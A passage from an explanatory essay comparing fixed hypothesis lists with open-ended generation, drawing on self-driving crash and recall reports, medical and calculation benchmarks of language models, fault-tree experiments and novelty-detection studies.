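The repair doesn't settle the question either, since the new software is meant both to recognise construction zones better and to give them higher priority. The updated cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, so they no longer need a definite label before acting more cautiously. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber's planner was least cautious when it had no definite label.

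An earlier Waymo recall involved an error only in how the car responded to a hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, a car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, and then slow down without stopping. Better novelty detection would not have fixed this, because the car had detected the hazard but the planner's rule for it was wrong.

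### How often it happens

An investigation can trace a failure through every stage, from the sensor to the label, the prediction, the brakes and the person who should have been watching. Benchmarks and laboratory experiments usually test only one or two of these stages. But investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so it is very hard to work out from these cases how common the failure is.

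Uber's cars made 50,000 trips on the Tempe route, with one death. A standard 95% interval for the true death rate runs from about one in 2 million trips to one in 9,000. Even that range is misleading, because it counts only trips on the route where the death occurred. A fair estimate would include Uber's other test routes, which had no fatal crashes.

The record of near misses would be more useful, since there were probably many. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day on the stretch of road where Herzberg died, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. The NTSB does not report how many people Uber's cars had labelled "other" as they crossed in front of the cars on earlier trips, or how often an operator had to step in. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the failure in Herzberg's case was rare, or common but usually corrected by operators.

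False alarms are just as hard to count. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents while its test cars were driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Unnecessary braking may have surprised some of those drivers, or they may have been careless. The NTSB does not break these crashes down by cause or report how many false alarms led Uber to adopt the suppression rule, so it is impossible to tell whether the rule prevented more harm than it caused over the whole period of testing.

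Recall reports have the same limitation. Zoox found no other event like the one in Las Vegas in its records, but it does not state how many times its cars had passed smoke safely. Waymo lists 13 cars that entered roadworks, but not how many stayed out. The count also depends on someone noticing, and a car that drives through a closed lane with no workers in it may leave only a log entry that nobody has a reason to open.

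Successful fallbacks are the least visible in crash and recall reports, because when a car stops for an object it cannot identify, whether a balloon or a child, nobody is hurt and nobody investigates. Cruise's cars must have braked for unlabelled "occupied space" many times, and some of those stops may have saved lives. The companies' logs could show how many, but the reports do not include them.

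## Fixed lists compared with open-ended generation

Crash and recall reports describe one design at a time. Researchers can compare a fixed list with open-ended generation more directly by asking the same model the same question twice, once with answer options and once without.

Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, compared fixed lists with open-ended generation on 162 cases from the medical part of MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU. Each model answered in one round by picking from up to ten options and in the other by writing a diagnosis and some alternatives. Doctors on the research team compared the written diagnosis with the answer key. Gemini 3 Pro got 147 cases right with options (90.7%) and 144 without (88.9%). DeepSeek R1 got 140 right with options (86.4%) and 131 without (80.9%).

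Without options, Gemini missed 11 cases that it had solved with them, and solved 8 that it had missed. Neither model's fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but 162 cases are too few to rule out a real fall of about seven points for Gemini.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) found a much larger fall. When the options were removed from 2,576 medical exam questions, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Several of the models are small, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate without options, still fell from 90% to about 66%. The type of question probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. A question like "Which of the following can cause this rash?" may have dozens of right answers, but the key accepts only one, whereas a detailed case usually points to one diagnosis. Grading errors are a less likely cause. Another language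 model graded the free answers, and an independent expert who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49.

The gap also appears outside medicine. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered 86.9% of 850 news questions correctly when given answer options and about 71% without them. Accuracy fell 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini.

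In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on 670 calculation problems with and without answer options. Without options, a model had to write a program whose result was within 5% of the reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without. Some of the reference answers were wrong, which lowered scores more when there were no options. After they removed those problems and corrected for lucky guesses, the options still added 12 to 27 points, depending on the model.

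They also found that the options helped because a model that had miscalculated often picked the listed value nearest to its wrong result, sometimes after writing that its result was not on the list. GPT-5-mini did the same when it calculated 1.58198 and chose 1.618. This habit raises scores when the correct answer is listed, but it produces a wrong answer when the correct one is missing.

### How complete a list has to be

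These figures can be used to estimate roughly when a list is worth having. Suppose a system with a list is right in a share *a* of cases where the list contains the correct answer, and always wrong in the rest. Without a list, it would be right in a share *b* of all cases. The list then produces more right answers if it contains the correct answer in more than *b/a* of cases.

| Models and questions | With options | Without | The list must contain the truth in more than |
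|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, medical cases (Bajwa and colleagues) | 90.7% | 88.9% | 98% |
| DeepSeek R1, medical cases (Bajwa and colleagues) | 86.4% | 80.9% | 94% |
| Chatbots, news (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*) | 86.9% | about 71% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, calculations (Ran and colleagues) | 94.5% | 60.0% | 63% |
| 12 models, medical exams (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 82.3% | 50.9% | 62% |

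A fairly incomplete list can still beat free answers by this measure. But the calculation overstates the list's advantage, because exam questions have four to ten options and a working diagnostic system might need hundreds. It also treats all errors as equally bad. Stronger models tend to lose less accuracy without the options, so as models improve, a list has to be more complete to be worth keeping.

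Free answers are also harder to mark. Gemini gave 18 free answers that did not match the key, and doctors on Bajwa's team judged 17 of them clinically reasonable. Counting those as right would raise its score from 144 to 161 out of 162. That is probably too generous, since the judges wrote the study and knew which answers did not match the key. With a list, a computer can mark every answer the same way, without anyone deciding whether an answer is close enough.

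### Proposing the possible diagnoses

The main advantage of open-ended generation is that a system can propose a correct hypothesis that its designers left out. Doctors work this way when they make a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, which they then narrow with tests.

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 language models 29 cases from a medical manual, releasing the information in stages. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. But once they had the full information, all of them reached the right final diagnosis over 90% of the time, according to a statement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, titled *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*.

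The 80% figure is weaker evidence against free generation than it looks. The manual's questions ask the reader to select every option that applies. Medical students matched each reply to those options and gave credit only if it included all the right ones and none of the wrong ones. If a question has ten options and a model independently judges each one correctly 85% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time. On the paper's more lenient accuracy measure, the models scored only about 21 points lower on questions about the differential diagnosis than on questions about the final diagnosis. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off.

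In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026, doctors rated lists of possible diagnoses for 76 emergency patients without knowing whether each list came from a large language model or a physician. At the first assessment, when the least information was available, the model's list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that this was a second-opinion exercise and involved no real-time decisions.

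Brodeur's measure is more relevant for a system whose list might not contain the right answer. A system that proposes the right disease along with two wrong ones fails by Rao's measure, but a doctor can still order the test that finds the disease.

Language models have added diagnoses that clinicians in African primary care clinics had not considered. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that 94% of about 1,470 responses offered new diagnostic insights. One clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman, and the model identified anaemia from her blood results. But 24 responses, about one in 60, had major gaps or misleading information. One omitted a pregnancy test for a woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Clinicians have to check every suggestion to catch such errors, which they may not do when they are busy.

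### Lengthening the list

Designers who keep a fixed list can lengthen it so that it more often contains the correct hypothesis, but each new entry gives a novel input another chance to produce a false match. If each entry wrongly matches a novel input 1% of the time, independently of the others, a list of *n* entries produces at least one false match with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Entries | Chance that a novel input matches at least one | Error rate per entry that would keep this at 10% |
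|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.05% |
| 54 | 42% | 0.19% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.11% |
| 1,200 | over 99.99% | 0.009% |

A longer list can still reduce the total number of errors. Suppose Dietterich's 54 insect taxa make up half of the insects in a net. Out of 1,000 insects, 500 are unlisted, and the classifier accepts 42% of them, or about 210. If the list grows to 1,200 species and covers 98% of the insects, only 20 are unlisted. The classifier accepts nearly all 20, but makes only about a tenth as many errors. This calculation leaves out the errors that occur because a longer list gives each listed insect more species to be confused with.

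The total false-match rate depends heavily on whether the entries' false matches are independent. If every entry falsely matches the same 1% of novel inputs, the total stays at 1% however long the list is. Experiments suggest that the entries' similarity to the input matters more than their number.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, took sets of five four-option questions about the same reading passage and merged their options into a single list of 20. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The researchers then kept the lists at 20 options but replaced the wrong ones with answers to questions about other passages. All 11 text models scored at least as high as they had with four options, so the extra options lowered scores only when they were plausible.

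In those tests, the correct answer was on the list. When the researchers deleted two of the five correct answers from each list, seven of the eight open-weight models still answered 87% to 100% of the affected questions, although the prompt allowed "none". With four options and "none of these" printed as a choice, the same seven models answered 38% to 56%. The four-option version was shorter and also listed "none of these", so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from length.

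A similar pattern appears in models that compare images with written names. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, adding 5,000 dictionary names as a catch-all barely reduced the share of novel images accepted, while adding 20 close relatives of each class reduced it far more. Adding "horse" and "donkey" to an animal classifier's list would change how it labels a zebra, but adding a thousand kinds of furniture probably would not. "Horse" would still be a mistake, though a less harmful one than "elephant".

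### What a list makes possible

With a fixed list, probabilities are always relative to the same set of hypotheses, so their meaning stays stable. Suppose the cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues treats all proposed dishes as equally likely at the start. It has proposed oatmeal and a parfait, and the person's actions have a likelihood of 0.03 under oatmeal and 0.02 under the parfait. The robot gives oatmeal 60%. If it then proposes pancakes, with a likelihood of 0.05, oatmeal drops to 30%, although the person has done nothing new. If the robot had proposed only oatmeal, its probability would have been 100%. A rule such as "act when the top probability passes 90%" would then depend partly on how many dishes the language model happened to suggest.

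A list that includes an option to abstain also makes it easier for a model to decline. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts more and more of a model's input. At the highest level of corruption, two Qwen models were right 57% to 72% of the time when they could pick a listed option for abstaining, and 8% to 22% of the time when they had to write a suitable refusal themselves.

The strongest argument for a fixed list comes from safety engineering. Dietterich describes the usual method for designing a system that could hurt people. Engineers define the task and operating conditions, list the known hazards, set a safety margin around each, and design the controls to stay outside those margins. They can then test the response to every hazard on the list. Testing 50 variations of each of 20 hazards takes 1,000 tests, and a regulator can check which ones the system passed. A system that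 describes hazards in its own words might produce descriptions for which nobody has tested a response, and engineers cannot count these in advance.

Dietterich describes the method's weakness as "robust yet fragile". To save money and weight, engineers trim the design until it only just meets the margins for the listed hazards. This leaves little margin for unlisted hazards, and a small change in operating conditions can cause a new kind of failure.

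A system that checks only for listed hazards can also fail to detect gaps in the list. Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's records show that it kept the required distance, so its software finds no problem, although the pedestrian would have been in danger if she had stood still.

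### The causes people forget

Engineers often organise the possible causes of a system failure in a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks causes down into more specific ones. Many trees include a branch for "all other problems", and someone has to estimate how often it applies.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. They showed participants a tree of reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery, a faulty ignition system or vandalism, and asked what share of failures each branch would cause. People who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" about 8%. Others saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had given 39%. Their figure for "all other problems" should have been about 47%, but it was only 14%. Experienced mechanics also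 gave the missing causes too little weight.

Some participants may have counted missing causes under the branches they could see, for example by treating a faulty starter as a battery problem. That would be a reasonable way to use a short list, and it would exaggerate the effect. But the gap between 14% and 47% is large, and the mechanics should have known which parts were missing.

A designer might set the prior for a catch-all hypothesis by looking at a list of diseases or object types and guessing how often none will apply. That designer is in the same position as the participants and will probably guess too low. The designer can avoid this problem by counting the unlisted inputs in a hand-sorted sample, as the ecologists could do with their nets.

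### Generating an answer, then checking it

Several designs try to combine the openness of generation with the discipline of a list. In *generate-then-verify*, the system works in stages:

1. It proposes one or more candidates without seeing a list.
2. It tests each candidate against the evidence, using a check that the candidate could fail.
3. It accepts a candidate that passes. If none passes, it proposes more or declines to answer.

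The second step has to judge each candidate separately, because ranking them would still pick a winner when all of them are bad. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) describes a version of this for multiple-choice tests, in which a model sees one option at a time and judges it right or wrong, so it can reject every option.

Checking works best when a computer can do it. In the tests by Ran and colleagues, the model writes a program and the computer runs it, so the model cannot present a calculation that it never did. Some problems require repeated calculation, such as finding a particle's diameter when a necessary correction depends on the diameter itself. Models that answered in prose often stopped after one round, while the programs could continue until the answer stopped changing.

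For models that program well, the two methods differed in accuracy by no more than about three points. The main benefit was that people could see what the model had calculated. Running a program does not test whether the model chose the right formula, and even the strongest models often used a familiar method when the problem's conditions ruled it out.

Even when a system verifies its candidates, the chance of accepting a bad one grows with the number it tries. If a check has an independent 1% chance of passing each bad candidate, a system that tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of accepting at least one. Limiting the number of attempts or making the check stricter for later attempts reduces this risk.

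The check also needs evidence other than the data that suggested the hypothesis because, as with predictive checks, a hypothesis is bound to fit the data it came from.

### Letting the list grow

A system can also keep a list and add to it. When it flags an input as novel, a person identifies the input, and the system learns the new entry. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Novelty Detection and Accommodation in NLP* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) turns this process into an experiment called NoveltyTask.

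Researchers trained a language model to recognise who wrote Amazon product reviews, using 500 reviews from each of 100 authors. They then tested it on 20,000 new reviews, half of them by 100 authors it had never seen. For each review, the model had to name a known author or flag the review as novel. The researchers revealed the true author of every review it correctly flagged, and the model learned from those examples before a second test on all 200 authors. Good detection helps on both tests, because a model that misses a new author's reviews gets no examples to learn from before the second.

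The simplest detector, the top softmax probability, did best in the first stage. When it flagged 10,000 reviews, it caught 76 to 85 of each new author's 100 reviews in most cases, so about a fifth of its alarms were false. The table shows the second test's results for three ways of learning from the revealed examples.

| How the model learned the new authors | Reviews by the original authors identified | Reviews by new authors identified |
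|---|---|---|
| Trained again from the start on old and new examples | 89.1% | 64.0% |
| Continued training on new examples only | 1.3% | 80.5% |
| Continued training on new examples and a sample of old ones | 84.2% | 75.1% |

The middle row is an extreme case of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it knew while learning something new. A team that added entries this way would replace one closed list with another. Mixing in a sample of old examples largely prevented the forgetting and took less training than starting again, but it scored about five points lower on the original authors than full retraining did.

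The amount of feedback also mattered. When the detector flagged only 1,000 reviews and the model was retrained from scratch, it identified about 10% of the new authors' reviews. In practice, someone has to check each flagged review, whereas the experiment supplied perfect labels automatically. New authors also wrote half of the reviews. If they had written one in 1,000, the people checking would have spent most of their time on false alarms.

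Dietterich notes that adding a category is one of the easier repairs, because the team can collect examples and retrain the system. But a new hazard may require a new sensor, or a new quantity for the system to track, before any training can help.

Some assistants add entries to their lists without a reviewer. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that builds a list of things in a user's life, such as a blue cup or a puppy called Timi. When something comes up in conversation, the system searches its stored descriptions for the closest matches, giving more weight to recent ones because some things, such as a puppy, change in appearance. A language model then decides whether the thing matches an existing entry or needs a new one.

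If the system mistakes a new dog for Timi, it stores the new dog's details under Timi's name. If it fails to recognise Timi, it creates a second entry, and neither entry has the full history. Hong and colleagues reduce these duplicates by periodically looking for similar entries and merging them. Merging cannot separate two dogs stored under one name, and no one reviews the list to catch the mistake. The mistake matters little with a puppy, but in medical records it could put one patient's allergies under another's name.

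### Open interpretation with a fixed set of actions

A designer can also leave the interpretation of inputs open and fix only what the system may do. A car might describe what it sees in any words, but choose only among continuing, slowing, stopping and calling a remote operator. Engineers can then test those four responses thoroughly, which preserves much of the benefit of a hazard list.

Such a system calculates the average loss of each action, weighted by the probability of each interpretation, and picks the action with the lowest average. Suppose an object lies in the road. Stopping has a loss of 1 whatever the object is, and driving on has a loss of 1,000 if the object is a person and 0 otherwise. The system assigns a probability of 90% to a rolled carpet, 9% to a cardboard box and 1% to a person lying down. Driving on has an average loss of 10, compared with 1 for stopping, so the car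 stops without having to identify the object, even though a carpet is the most likely interpretation.

The design depends on how the system connects interpretations to actions. Uber's rule that an "other" object would stay still showed why this matters. The design also depends on the language model proposing the dangerous interpretation. If the model suggests only the carpet and the box, driving on appears harmless.

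The designer could reserve some probability for interpretations that nobody has proposed. With the costs above, if the designer reserves 1% and assumes that a fifth of unproposed interpretations involve a person, driving on has an average cost of 2, so the car stops. But it would then stop for every object, even a carpet it has identified perfectly. To avoid that, the system has to reserve less when one of the proposals fits the scene well, so it still needs a novelty score.
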